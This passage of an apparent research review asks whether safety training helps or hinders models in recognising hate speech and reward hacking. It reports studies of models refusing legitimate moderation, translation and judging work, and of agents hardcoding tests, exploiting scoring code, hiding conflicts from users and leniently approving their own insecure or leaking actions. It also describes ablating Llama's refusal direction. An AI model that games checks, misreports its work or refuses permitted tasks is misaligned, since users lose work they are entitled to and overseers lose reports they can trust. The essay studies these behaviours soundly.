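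Studies of commercial models can't compare them with their base versions, but they show that bias depends on the form of the question. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, tested seven models and concluded that alignment suppresses stereotypes in obvious tests and leaves them in subtle ones. Some of their figures show the opposite. When GPT-5.4-mini answered questions about who should receive a job or resource, which were among the most obvious tests, it chose the stereotype every time. On sentence completions, which were meant to be subtler, it did so 57 per cent of the time. The model refused 23 per cent of the obvious questions and 2 per cent of the subtler ones, so alignment had taught it to decline some obvious questions without making its remaining answers any fairer.

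A model can also recognise a person's race and then disregard what that person reports. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) asked models how much they trusted a person's report about the colour of a chip. The smaller of two OpenAI models, set to reason at length, gave the report no weight 46 per cent of the time when the prompt described the person as Black, and 9 per cent of the time when it described them as white. The larger OpenAI model showed no such gap, and Claude Opus 5 never dismissed a report.

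The models' stated reasons mentioned race in 65 per cent of the dismissals involving the English word "Black", but in none of those involving its Spanish translation, *negro*. Stated reasons are an unreliable guide to what caused an answer, but this difference fits the idea that a model's caution about race can depend on particular words rather than on whether a text concerns race.

### Avoiding a subject by not reading it

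*Aligned but Blind* suggests a mechanism that the other experiments on avoidance training hadn't tested. A model may learn to avoid a behaviour partly by not reading ambiguous inputs in their sensitive sense. Suppose training penalises stereotyped statements about race. The model can avoid the penalty by noticing when a text concerns race and answering carefully, or by treating fewer texts as being about race, so that race doesn't come up in its answers. Both strategies could earn the same reward, but the second makes the model worse at detecting stereotyped statements.

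The infestation post is ambiguous in this way. A model that had learned the second strategy might treat it as a complaint about pests and pass it, while still catching a post that names the families' nationality and calls them vermin. No one has tested this with hateful posts, but the operator could do so fairly easily by rewriting some ambiguous posts to make their target explicit. If the model flagged the rewritten posts but passed the originals, it would have the concept but be failing to apply it.

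Avoidance may not be the cause, however. Alignment also trains a model to follow instructions, which might teach it to settle on one meaning of any ambiguous word, and in a list of everyday objects the more natural meaning of "black" is the colour. Researchers could test this explanation with words whose meanings are all harmless, such as "bat" (the animal or the sports equipment). If the aligned model settled on one meaning where the base model did not, the weakened recognition could be explained without training about race. A more decisive experiment would train two copies of one base model on the same instructions, add examples of avoiding racial stereotypes for only one of them, and then compare how the two copies read "black".

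## Safety-tuned models asked to analyse harmful material

The forum operator may never find out how a model would classify the infestation post, because the request to sort the posts can fail first. The company that runs the model may block the request with a separate filter, or the model may decline it. If the model does answer, it may be wrong.

The operator gets no usable verdict in any of the three cases, but they differ as evidence about recognition. A block by an outside filter gives no evidence about the model. A refusal leaves open whether the model recognised the hate, since a model can represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Only a wrong answer is direct evidence of poor recognition, and even then the model may have ranked the posts correctly but set its threshold in the wrong place. Studies of finished models often combine these failures, and some of their results look quite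 different when the failures are separated.

### Refusals counted as verdicts

In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) tested a small OpenAI model, then the default for free ChatGPT users. They gave it 500 memes from a dataset in which the same words can be hateful with one picture and harmless with another. They told the model to describe the picture, explain the text, work out how the two interact, and finish with "Hateful" or "Not Hateful". Of the 487 usable replies, 144 were refusals such as "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that."

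The researchers assumed that hateful content had triggered every refusal, so they scored each one as a verdict of "hateful" with 90 per cent confidence. Under this rule the model identified 113 of the 125 hateful memes and wrongly flagged 104 of the 362 harmless ones. The paper labels these figures as excluding refusals, but the two groups add up to 487 memes, so the figures appear to include refusals.

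That makes it very hard to assess how well the model recognises hateful memes. It actually called only 73 memes hateful, and the paper doesn't report how many of the refused memes were hateful. The totals allow anything from 40, in which case all 73 verdicts were correct, to 113, in which case none were and the model's apparent success came entirely from refusals. The measured accuracy depends just as heavily on the scoring rule.

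| Treatment of the 144 refusals | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Counted as "hateful" | 76% |
| Left out | Between 75% and 97% |
| Counted as wrong | Between 53% and 68% |

Selvanayagam and Kurti blame the refusals on filters that check the text and the picture separately, before the model can consider them together. To test this, they asked the model to analyse the picture from each refused meme without the text. The model refused 72 of the pictures and accepted the other 72. They concluded that the picture had triggered the original refusal in the first group and the text had triggered it in the second. One meme in the second group, which the dataset labels as harmless, has the text "indians evolution after 15august1947", a reference to the date of Indian independence.

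The test can't show that a filter caused the refusals. An apology could come from the model itself. The researchers never sent the text alone, so some refusals may have depended on the combination of text and picture. The second request also used a different prompt. Several of the refused pictures show famous people, including Adolf Hitler and Leonardo DiCaprio, and a model might decline to analyse photographs of people for reasons unrelated to hate. A model can also refuse a request once and answer it the next time, so one attempt per picture is not enough to identify the cause.

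### What GPT-5 refused to classify

*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of newer models, gives enough detail to examine the refusals themselves. (This research group is different from the one that studied "black" and "white".) The test uses 1,178 posts that each combine a text and a picture, with separate labels for the text, the picture and the combination. For instance, a post that quotes a hateful meme to condemn it has a hateful picture but is harmless as a whole.

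When the researchers asked GPT-5 to sort the posts into five kinds of hate or "not hate", it refused 261 of them, or 22.16 per cent. The other eight models each refused less than 1 per cent. The researchers then tried a procedure based on a courtroom trial. One model acted as prosecutor and looked for signs of hate, a second acted as defender and looked for harmless explanations, and a judge read the post and the arguments before giving a verdict. With GPT-5 as the judge, refusals fell to 77, or 6.54 per cent.

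The table groups the refusals by the content of the posts. The totals leave out six posts that the procedure failed to process.

| Type of post | Posts | Refused when asked directly | Refused as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hateful | 361 | 1 | 1 |
| Hateful text or picture, hateful as a whole | 358 | 118 | 39 |
| Hateful text or picture, harmless as a whole | 288 | 64 | 16 |
| Hateful text and picture, harmless as a whole | 66 | 44 | 8 |
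| Harmless text and picture, hateful as a whole | 99 | 34 | 13 |

GPT-5 refused to analyse two-thirds of the harmless posts whose text and picture both looked hateful, a higher rate than for posts that really were hateful. The text seems to have mattered more than the picture. When only one of them looked hateful in a harmless post, GPT-5 refused 39 per cent of the time if it was the text and 11 per cent if it was the picture. We would expect this pattern from a system that reacts to alarming material regardless of how the post uses it.

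The last row doesn't fit that account. GPT-5 refused about a third of the posts in which neither part looked hateful but the combination was, compared with one of the 361 harmless posts. The refusals don't show why it treated the two groups differently. GPT-5 may have recognised the insinuation. A simpler explanation is that the subject matter alone could have prompted the refusals, because the researchers made these posts by pairing stereotypes with pictures of the group concerned.

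Sun and colleagues left refusals out of their accuracy figures. This makes GPT-5 look much better at the task than an operator would find it, and it hides much of the benefit of the trial procedure. Of the 261 refused posts, 152 were hateful and 109 were harmless. If they had counted refusals as verdicts of "hateful", as Selvanayagam and Kurti did, those verdicts would have been right only 58 per cent of the time.

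| GPT-5's accuracy | Asked directly | As judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals left out | 80.5% | 86.9% |
| Refusals counted as wrong | 62.6% | 81.2% |

The first row comes from the paper, and the second is calculated from its counts. The second row is more useful to somebody who needs a verdict on every post. Neither row is enough to show whether GPT-5 can recognise hate, because the first leaves out many of the difficult posts and the second counts unwillingness to answer as inability to recognise hate.

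### Why the refusals fell

Sun and colleagues think GPT-5 became more willing to answer because the procedure asked it to weigh evidence rather than to produce hateful content. But the direct prompt had also asked for a judgement, telling GPT-5 to act as a safety classifier and decide whether the post was hateful. As the judge, GPT-5 also saw arguments from a different model, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Plus, which played the prosecutor and the defender. It may have answered more often because it could rely on those arguments. Asking GPT-5 to weigh the evidence without showing it the arguments would have separated the two explanations.

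The procedure also introduced a few failures. The five OpenAI and Google models that refused nothing when asked directly each had exactly six refusals when they acted as judges. The paper reports that "API constraints" stopped six posts at the first stage, which Qwen3-VL-Plus handled. A filter on Qwen's service most likely blocked these posts before the judges saw them. If so, about six of GPT-5's remaining 77 refusals came from that filter.

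### Models that answer and get it wrong

GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused nothing in the same study, so its mistakes are easier to interpret. On the simpler question of whether a post was hateful, it missed only 26 of the 462 hateful posts, but it wrongly flagged 175 of the 289 posts in which one hateful-looking part was harmless in context.

One of these posts contained a meme threatening trans women and text calling the meme "violence wrapped in hate speech". GPT-4o classified the post as hateful. A forum that used it to remove hateful posts would also have removed many posts opposing hate. With the prosecutor's and defender's arguments, its accuracy on these posts rose from 39 to 77 per cent. GPT-4o therefore had much of the ability it needed to judge them, but didn't show it when asked one direct question.

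GPT-5-mini didn't refuse anything either, but it wrongly flagged 197 of the 289 posts and missed at least 78 of the roughly 100 posts whose hatefulness emerged only from the combination. Caution alone can't explain both mistakes, because a model that was merely too ready to flag posts would have caught more implicit hate. GPT-5-mini seems instead to react to openly hateful words and images and overlook insinuation.

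The infestation post is the kind that GPT-5-mini tended to miss. A similar post in the dataset complains of "weeds in the white roses", with a picture that makes the weeds a metaphor for people who aren't white. GPT-4o caught most implicit hate but took this post to be about flowers. When given the arguments, it recognised the metaphor and explained it. The procedure failed on another post, which used "dishwasher" as a slur for women, because the prosecutor didn't recognise the slang and dismissed the case before the judge could consider it.

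These results don't show whether avoidance training caused the models' mistakes, because Sun and colleagues didn't test a version of GPT-4o or GPT-5-mini without safety training. They also wrote many of the difficult posts with the help of AI models, so real posts might produce different error rates.

It can also be unclear whether the model or the label is wrong. Selvanayagam and Kurti describe a meme that pairs a picture of a Native American with the words "bank took your house?". The dataset labels it as harmless, and they say GPT-4o mini invented a connection to the historical displacement of Native Americans. But the joke makes little sense without that connection, so the model may have understood the meme and classified it as hateful when the dataset did not.

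### Rewriting hate speech

A forum operator might also ask a model to rewrite a post without the abuse. In this task, called detoxification, the model has to work out which parts to change, but it doesn't have to judge whether the post is hateful. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) used a one-sentence instruction to ask nine models to detoxify tens of thousands of toxic English posts while keeping each post's meaning. The models included GPT-4o mini and open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families.

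Refusal rates ranged from 2.7 per cent (Qwen3 30B on one of the three datasets) to 32.5 per cent (Mixtral on another). The researchers also counted a reply as a refusal if the model rewrote the post but added moral commentary. The model could do the work in those cases, so the rates overstate how often the models withheld an answer.

To find out which target groups the refusals affected, Im and colleagues divided each group's share of the refused posts by its share of all the posts:

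$$R_c = \frac{\text{share of group } c \text{ among refused posts}}{\text{share of group } c \text{ among all posts}}$$

On average, the share of refusals involving posts about nationality was 1.63 times those posts' share of the dataset, the highest ratio of any category. Religion followed at 1.49 and political ideology at 1.36, while gender and sex had the lowest ratio, 0.81. An operator relying on these models would therefore get the least help with posts like the infestation post if the families were attacked because of their nationality.

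The ratios don't show that mentioning a group caused the refusals. The refused posts had higher toxicity scores on average than the datasets as a whole, and the researchers didn't compare equally toxic posts about different groups. Attacks on people's nationality may have been more severe.

Im and colleagues also found a way to reduce refusals, though it doesn't necessarily improve recognition. Because GPT-4o mini refused only 0.44 per cent of posts in a Chinese dataset, the researchers translated English posts into Chinese, had the model detoxify them, and translated the results back. This reduced refusals on one dataset from 11.78 to 1.09 per cent.

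The researchers suspect that models refuse so rarely in Chinese because they are less sensitive to harmful content in that language. If so, the method works partly by making hate harder for the model to detect. The translation may also have removed some of the abuse before the text reached GPT-4o mini. A model can therefore refuse less often while recognising hate less well, so an operator would need to check the rewritten posts as well as count them.

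### Judges that wouldn't judge

AI safety researchers have the same difficulty when they use models as research tools. In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of safe and unsafe requests in English and ten African languages. They wanted one model to judge how well others had answered these requests, so they had to show it both the request and the reply. They tried three recent models as the judge and retried each blocked judgement up to three times. The table shows how many judgements still failed.

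| Judge | Unsafe, African languages | Unsafe, English | Safe, African languages | Safe, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 70.8% | 62.9% | 10.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 36.3% | 5.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Fable 5 failed so often that the researchers stopped testing it to save money. The paper doesn't separate judgements that a filter blocked from those that the model declined. It also describes a sample of 500 judgements per model, but its table shows larger totals, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain. The differences between the three models are still far too large for this to matter much.

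Claude's judgements failed more than six times as often on unsafe requests as on safe ones in the African languages, and about 18 times as often in English. Something in Anthropic's system, either the model or a filter, therefore distinguished the two well. An evaluation that counted each failure as a wrong verdict would have missed this. It would also have been unfair to conclude that Claude recognised harm better than GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol hardly ever failed and so gave no comparable evidence.

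Gemini failed seven times as often on unsafe requests in African languages as on the English versions of the same requests. Since the content was the same, the difference must have come from how the model or the filter handles these languages.

Azime and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Sol as their judge. Speakers of Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba checked samples of its judgements and agreed with 87 to 96 per cent of them, depending on the language and the type of label. The reviewers apparently saw the model's label before deciding, which may have raised agreement. Even so, the results show that a safety-tuned model can examine harmful material without refusing and judge it reasonably well.

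The chosen judge's ratings then showed that many smaller models avoided helping with unsafe requests in African languages only because their replies were garbled, incomplete or irrelevant. A simple count of harmful replies would have treated this as good behaviour. These models avoided giving harmful help without recognising the requests as unsafe, and this didn't require safety training.

Refusals also affected how researchers built the datasets. Azime and colleagues had xAI's Grok 3 write their scenarios, partly because safety mechanisms sometimes stopped other models from dealing with sensitive topics. Sun and colleagues avoided refusals by having models write hateful posts with a placeholder for the insult, then replacing the placeholder with an insult from a list. Both methods worked, but they may skew a test of hate recognition towards the kinds of hate that a permissive model writes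 well or that fit around an inserted slur.

### Court rulings

When a commercial service doesn't answer a request, it is hard to tell whether a filter intervened or the model refused. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids this problem because the researchers ran models with publicly available weights themselves. They took 100 passages, most of them about sexual offences, from public rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. The court already uses AI models to draft translations and summaries, which its staff can check. The researchers turned the passages into 5,200 requests in German, French, Italian and English, and sent each request to five models three times.

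| Model | Refused to summarise | Refused to translate | Added a warning to a summary | Added a warning to a translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen3 did all the work without comment, so safety training doesn't inevitably lead to refusals. Gemma 4 almost never refused but attached a warning to a quarter of its translations. The warnings are more informative than refusals because a model that warns about a passage's content has evidently noticed it, whereas a refusal without explanation doesn't show whether the model did.

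Across the five models, 19 per cent of requests produced a refusal or a warning at least once in three attempts, but only 6 per cent did so every time. When a model refuses to summarise a passage on one attempt and summarises it on the next, the refusal can't be due to a lack of ability. An operator could therefore send the infestation post several times before concluding that the model can't give a verdict.

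Llama's refusals also varied with the wording of the request. It refused 13.6 per cent of requests to translate a set of 100 passages into French and 1.9 per cent of requests to translate the same passages into German. Telling it in one sentence that it was an assistant at the court halved its refusals on a sample of requests. A longer instruction that explicitly allowed it to reproduce disturbing content mostly reduced the warnings and had only a moderate effect on refusals. The researchers ran each instruction only once per request, so the comparison between the instructions is less certain than the main results.

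### One model before and after its refusals

Most studies of this kind compare finished models from different companies, which differ in much more than their safety training. Wuhrmann and colleagues came closer to a matched comparison by removing from Llama the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had described. They used a program that searches for the change that removes the most refusals while altering the model's other behaviour as little as possible. Refusals on the court texts fell from 6.8 per cent to zero, and warnings from 7.9 to 5.1 per cent. Translation quality dropped by less than 0.1 on a five-point scale.

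The comparison also showed a failure that a count of refusals would miss. According to one judge model, the original model softened or left out explicit details of the offence in 12.3 per cent of its summaries, compared with 3.7 per cent after the change. Such a summary may be worse than a refusal for a court, or for an operator who wants to know what is wrong with a post, because the reader has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

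This result is less reliable than the others. The three judge models the researchers tried often disagreed about which summaries had been softened. Every summary also leaves something out, and the two versions of Llama wrote summaries of different lengths. The researchers read some of the summaries themselves and found that the original model sometimes omitted crucial details that the altered model kept. This suggests the original model had taken in those details but didn't report them.

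An operator could use a model with its refusals removed to sort posts, but the removal affects more than sorting. It did little harm to the model's general knowledge, but lowered its score on a test of common misconceptions from 71.5 to 64.4. The model's rate of compliance with harmful requests on a standard test rose from 14.5 to 55.5 per cent. Removing refusals also doesn't restore the model to its state before safety training, since any other changes from that training remain. Comparing the model with and without refusals can therefore show what the refusals were hiding, but not whether safety training improved or damaged recognition.

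### Why harmless requests get caught

*Discern Truth from Falsehood*, which described the usual set-up for refusal training, proposes a reason why models refuse legitimate requests. Training on a toxic prompt changes the model's weights to make refusal more likely, and this change also affects how the model responds to other prompts. The effect on another prompt depends on how similar the two prompts' gradients are, where a prompt's gradient is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make refusing it more likely.

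To a first approximation, one training step on a toxic prompt $x$ changes the log-probability of the refusal $r$ for another prompt $x'$ by

$$\Delta \log \pi(r \mid x') \approx \eta \; g(x) \cdot g(x'),$$

where $g(x)$ and $g(x')$ are the gradients for the two prompts and $\eta$ is the size of the step. Suppose the toxic prompt asks for a hateful post, and the other asks whether a hateful post breaks the forum's rules. If both gradients have length 10, their cosine similarity is 0.9 and $\eta$ is 0.001, the step adds 0.09 to the log-probability of refusing the second prompt. That makes the refusal about 9 per cent more likely. With a similarity of 0.1, it would become only 1 per cent more likely.

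According to the paper, the gradients for toxic prompts and prompts that only look toxic are similar, so refusals of both rise together. To reduce this effect, the paper adds a stage before safety training, called contrastive refinement, that trains the model to treat the two kinds of prompt differently, so that learning to refuse one carries over less to the other. The paper reports that the model then refused fewer harmless prompts and still refused toxic ones, with little damage to its general abilities.

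If this explanation is right, refusal training doesn't reliably teach a model the distinction it needs, and developers get better results by teaching that distinction first. But fewer refusals don't prove that the model has learned to recognise toxicity. Zhao and colleagues found that, partway through the prompt, models already grouped the harmless requests they went on to refuse with other harmless ones. The extra training stage may help a model use a distinction it already encodes.

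### Refusal training that improved the verdicts

Azime and colleagues tested this more directly by measuring models' verdicts before and after refusal training. They fine-tuned small open models on unsafe requests paired with refusals and safe requests paired with helpful replies, without telling the models which requests were unsafe. They then asked the models whether new requests were safe or unsafe. The results are F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100.

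Refusal training made Tiny Aya Earth, a multilingual model from Cohere, better at judging whether requests in African languages were safe, raising its score from 75.5 to 86.8. A second copy, which also learned to state whether each request was safe and what kind of harm it involved, reached 86.4, so refusal training alone worked about as well. In AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, refusal training raised the score on English requests from 41.8 to 82.0 but made the model worse at naming the kind of harm.

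The data may explain why this refusal training worked so well. The researchers used two safe and two unsafe requests for each scenario, so a model couldn't succeed by refusing a whole subject. The refusals also included explanations of what was wrong with the request. For example, a request for a speech about a foreign plot in Togo was refused because the speech would spread unsubstantiated allegations.

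Some of the improvement may not come from better recognition. Random guessing on a balanced set of requests would score about 50, so AfriqueQwen's initial 41.8 suggests that it was giving nearly the same answer to every request. Any training that corrected this would have raised its score. Fine-tuning a copy on unrelated questions and answers would have helped to rule out this explanation. Grok 3 also generated both the training and test requests, which may share a style that makes the unsafe ones easier to identify. Testing the model on requests written by people would have helped to check this.

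The models also judged only requests, so the improvement may not extend to finished texts like the infestation post.

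## Models as reviewers of conduct they are trained to avoid

Suppose the forum operator asks an AI agent, a model that can run programs and edit files by itself, to write a hate filter, and supplies 50 labelled posts for testing it. The agent could write a program that only stores the 50 labels. The program would pass every test but be useless on any other post. This is *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting how the score is calculated instead of doing the task. To recognise it, a reviewer has to compare a record of what the agent did with what the user wanted.

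### Models that recognise a hack and use it anyway

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report from an organisation that tests AI agents, gives several examples involving OpenAI's o3. In one, METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a calculation. o3 wrote a program that found the answer the scoring software had already calculated and returned it. METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

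On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its hacks were what the user wanted, so it either didn't recognise some hacks or didn't regard them as cheating. An early version of o3 hacked in 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on a second set, where it could see the whole scoring program. METR tried telling it not to cheat on one task, and this made almost no difference.

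Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, compared what seven newer models said about shortcuts with what they did. Each model first answered 200 written dilemmas, such as whether to mark a failing test as skipped so that the results looked clean. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut. It then attempted 20 small programming tasks six times each. In each task, one of the five tests contradicted the written specification. In 103 of the 120 attempts, the model changed its program to satisfy the faulty test.

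Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 episodes. For the other five models, Ozer and Nti had two AI judges read the reasoning and the final report from every episode in which the model cheated.

| Model | Episodes with cheating (of 120) | Reasoning noted the conflict | Reasoning called it a hack, hardcoding or cheating | Report explained the conflict clearly |
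|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 91 | 32 | 19 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 82 | 29 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 78 | 33 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 120 | 20 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 83 | 47 | 70 |

The models noticed the conflict in 97 per cent of these episodes, but some may have thought that satisfying the faulty test was allowed. They were told to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification took priority, all seven models stopped cheating, across all 280 episodes. The 34 per cent of episodes in which the models called their approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating in their reasoning are better evidence of recognition without avoidance. The true figure may be higher, because two of the models supplied only summaries of their reasoning.

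The last column shows whether the models reported the conflict. Kimi and Gemini both noticed it every time, but Kimi usually told the user and Gemini never clearly did.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that agents could complete honestly. In one, an agent had to predict a number for each row of a table, and rows from the same source, such as one device, appeared in both the training data and the public test. The agent could lower its error by averaging the answers it had already seen for that device, but this would not help with new devices. Across three such tasks and seven agents, AI judges classified 57 per cent of runs as reward hacking. Half the runs included a rule explicitly forbidding this kind of shortcut, and the rate in those runs was still 54 per cent.

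Prasad and colleagues had another model read what the agents wrote in the 681 runs that both judges had classified as hacking. In 92 per cent the agent showed some awareness of the problem, though general remarks about overfitting counted as awareness. In 43 per cent the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a good method. The agent explicitly questioned the method's validity in only 17 per cent.

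The rule against shortcuts had more effect on these comments than on the work. Among 238 matched pairs of runs in which the agent hacked both with and without the rule, the rule raised explicit doubts from 9.7 to 26.5 per cent, but the agents submitted their solutions anyway. Asking agents to label each experiment as valid or invalid did not reduce hacking. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, 56 per cent involved hacking with or without the labels.

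*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that a model learned to hack during reinforcement learning. The model could still identify the methods as hacks, but it described its own use of them as a way to prevent hacking.

These cases show that a model can recognise a behaviour without avoiding it, but not whether learning to avoid the behaviour makes a model better at recognising it. The two Claude models recognised the behaviour and avoided it, but they differ from the other models in many ways besides the amount of avoidance training they had.

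### Reviewing other agents' work

*BAITBENCH* suggests that cheating does not make a model a poor judge of cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 hacked in 76 per cent of its runs as an agent, more than any other model. As a judge, it agreed on 94 per cent of cases with GPT-5.4, which hacked in 50 per cent of runs. GLM-5.2, whose model family supplied none of the agents, agreed with Claude on 93.5 per cent of cases and with GPT-5.4 on 96.4 per cent.

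Agreement between models isn't proof that they are right. Prasad and colleagues also compared the judges with people on 25 usable cases, chosen mostly because they were difficult, and each judge matched the person in 19. The judges had an easier job than the agents because their instructions named the shortcut planted in each task, and they could see how badly a solution did on hidden data. The result shows that a model that often cheats can identify cheating when it knows what to look for.

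*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) gave detectors less help. The prompt gave general examples of reward hacking, such as tampering with tests, but did not describe the particular hack to look for. Detectors estimated the probability that each text showed reward hacking. The benchmark combines eleven public datasets, and the study tested detectors on 5,021 texts from six of them. These texts range from short answers stuffed with flattering words to long records of agents using software tools.

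The table covers the five models with complete results. The first column gives the ranking score that Longpre and colleagues used for toxicity, on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The last two columns give accuracy on the two datasets of long tool-use records and on the other four datasets.

| Detector | Ranking score | False alarms | Accuracy, tool use | Accuracy, other texts |
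|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

The best detectors did well for mostly small, cheap models with no special training for the task. Their main error was missing hacks in the tool-use records, where the four stronger models' detection rates were 25 to 28 percentage points lower than in the other texts. GPT-5 Nano's main error was flagging honest work as hacking. The tool-use records differ from the other texts in length, subject and source, so Quan and colleagues can't tell which of these differences made the records harder to judge.

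The overall scores probably overstate how well the detectors perform. Nearly three-quarters of the texts come from two datasets in which researchers asked a model to hack, and a hack written on request may be more obvious than one an agent finds by itself. The labels also vary in quality. *RH-Detect* takes them from the original datasets, where some came from people, some from AI judges and some from simple rules, and nobody checked the labels in one of the two large datasets.

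The benchmark doesn't show whether models that cheat less are better at detecting cheating, because Quan and colleagues didn't measure how often the six detectors themselves cheat. Neither Prasad and colleagues nor Ozer and Nti tested any of the six as agents, so their studies don't fill the gap. *BAITBENCH* measures both how often models cheat and how well they detect cheating for only two models, which is too few to establish a relationship.

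*RH-Detect* contains a reason to doubt that avoidance training would carry over to recognition. Quan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to detect hacking in multiple-choice answers, and its ranking score on new questions of that kind rose from 0.587 to 0.999. The same training lowered its score on ordinary texts from 0.783 to 0.492, which is no better than guessing. In this case even direct practice at recognition failed to transfer to a different format, and learning not to hack is even less similar to judging a transcript.

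A model may also give no verdict, as some did with hateful posts. Ozer and Nti first chose Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had never cheated on the programming tasks, as one of the judges of the agents' reasoning. Anthropic's service blocked most of the requests, which contained other models' reasoning, so Sonnet was unavailable as a reviewer. Ozer and Nti kept the other judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated in 86 per cent of its episodes on those tasks.

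### Judging an act the model has just taken

The models in *RH-Detect* reviewed only transcripts from elsewhere, but in practice developers often ask a model to check work it has just done, as the forum operator might after the agent finishes the hate filter. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models judge their own acts more leniently in this situation, even when the content is identical.

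The researchers tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one task, a model wrote a change to a real program and rated how correct it was, and the program's tests showed whether it worked. In another, the researchers planted comments in the code that led models to write insecure changes, then asked models how risky a change was or whether to approve it. Other tasks involved an assistant with access to a computer or to company email.

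The researchers varied where the model encountered the work. In the baseline, the work appeared in a new conversation as a proposal from the user. In the other two conditions, the model rated the work either in the same reply it wrote it in or in answer to a follow-up question.

In new conversations, the correctness ratings separated working changes from faulty ones almost perfectly, with a ranking score of 0.99. The score fell to 0.92 for ratings given in answer to a follow-up question and to 0.89 for ratings given in the same reply. Ratings rose more for faulty changes than for working ones, so the bias was strongest on the changes a reviewer most needs to catch.

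In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure change that it had just written. In the email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after sending the document. Large shifts in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

Telling a model that it had written the work had little effect on its ratings. Average ratings differed by at most about half a point whether the prompt attributed an insecure change to the same model, another model or nobody. The bias appeared when the work was in the conversation as the model's own earlier output. This may explain why Prasad and colleagues found no significant leniency towards a judge's own model family, since their judges read each run as a separate case. Letting a model reason more before answering didn't consistently reduce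 the bias.

A test on ready-made examples can easily miss a model's bias toward its own work. Suppose a developer collects 200 faulty changes written by people and other models, and inserts each into a conversation as if the reviewing model had written it. The model rates them 3 out of 10 on average, and the developer decides to accept anything rated 6 or higher. In use, the model rates its own faulty changes 5 on average, so many more of them pass. These figures are invented, but Khullar and colleagues found this pattern. In their programming tasks, the bias mostly disappeared when a model rated somebody else's work, even if the conversation presented that work as the model's own.

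To show the difference between a model's own work and outside examples, the paper compares GPT-5's ratings of its own changes with Claude Sonnet 4's ratings of the same changes. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the judge differs, as well as whether the judge wrote the changes. The drop from 0.99 to 0.89 doesn't depend on it, though. The researchers also had each model rate changes by every other model, and the leniency occurred mainly when models rated their own changes.

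Recognition therefore depends on more than the content, since a model that can identify an insecure code change may fail to flag it minutes after writing it. Khullar and colleagues didn't vary avoidance training, so it remains open whether training a model not to write insecure code would make it stricter or more lenient with the insecure code it still writes.

### What a direct test would look like

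To answer the question for reward hacking, researchers would have to train copies of one model differently and have them judge the same transcripts. No published study appears to have done this. The closest experiments are on other behaviours. For example, Azime and colleagues tested verdicts before and after refusal training, and Chen, Wang and colleagues studied mathematics.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained one version of each model on mathematics or programming tasks with a loophole and another on the same tasks without one. The versions trained with the loophole learned to hack. Comparing the two versions as judges would show how learning to hack affects a model's ability to recognise hacking. It would not show the effect of learning to avoid hacking, because the versions trained without a loophole never had one to resist.

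A direct test needs at least two copies of the same model, trained on the same programming tasks for the same number of steps. One copy's tasks would contain loopholes, with a penalty for every hack. The control copy's tasks would have the loopholes closed, so that it learned to program without learning anything about hacking. Before testing recognition, the researchers would have to run both copies as agents on new tasks with loopholes, to check that the first copy hacked less than the control.

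Both copies would then judge transcripts from other models, half of them hacks and half honest attempts at the same tasks, with labels that people had checked. Some of the hacks should be of kinds absent from training, in case the trained copy has only learned particular cues. The copies should see each transcript in a new conversation. They should judge their own work in a separate part of the test, because the self-attribution bias could otherwise hide the effect of the training.

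Refusals need separate treatment too. The invented results below are for 500 transcripts that contain hacks.

| | Control copy | Copy trained to avoid hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks caught | 400 | 320 |
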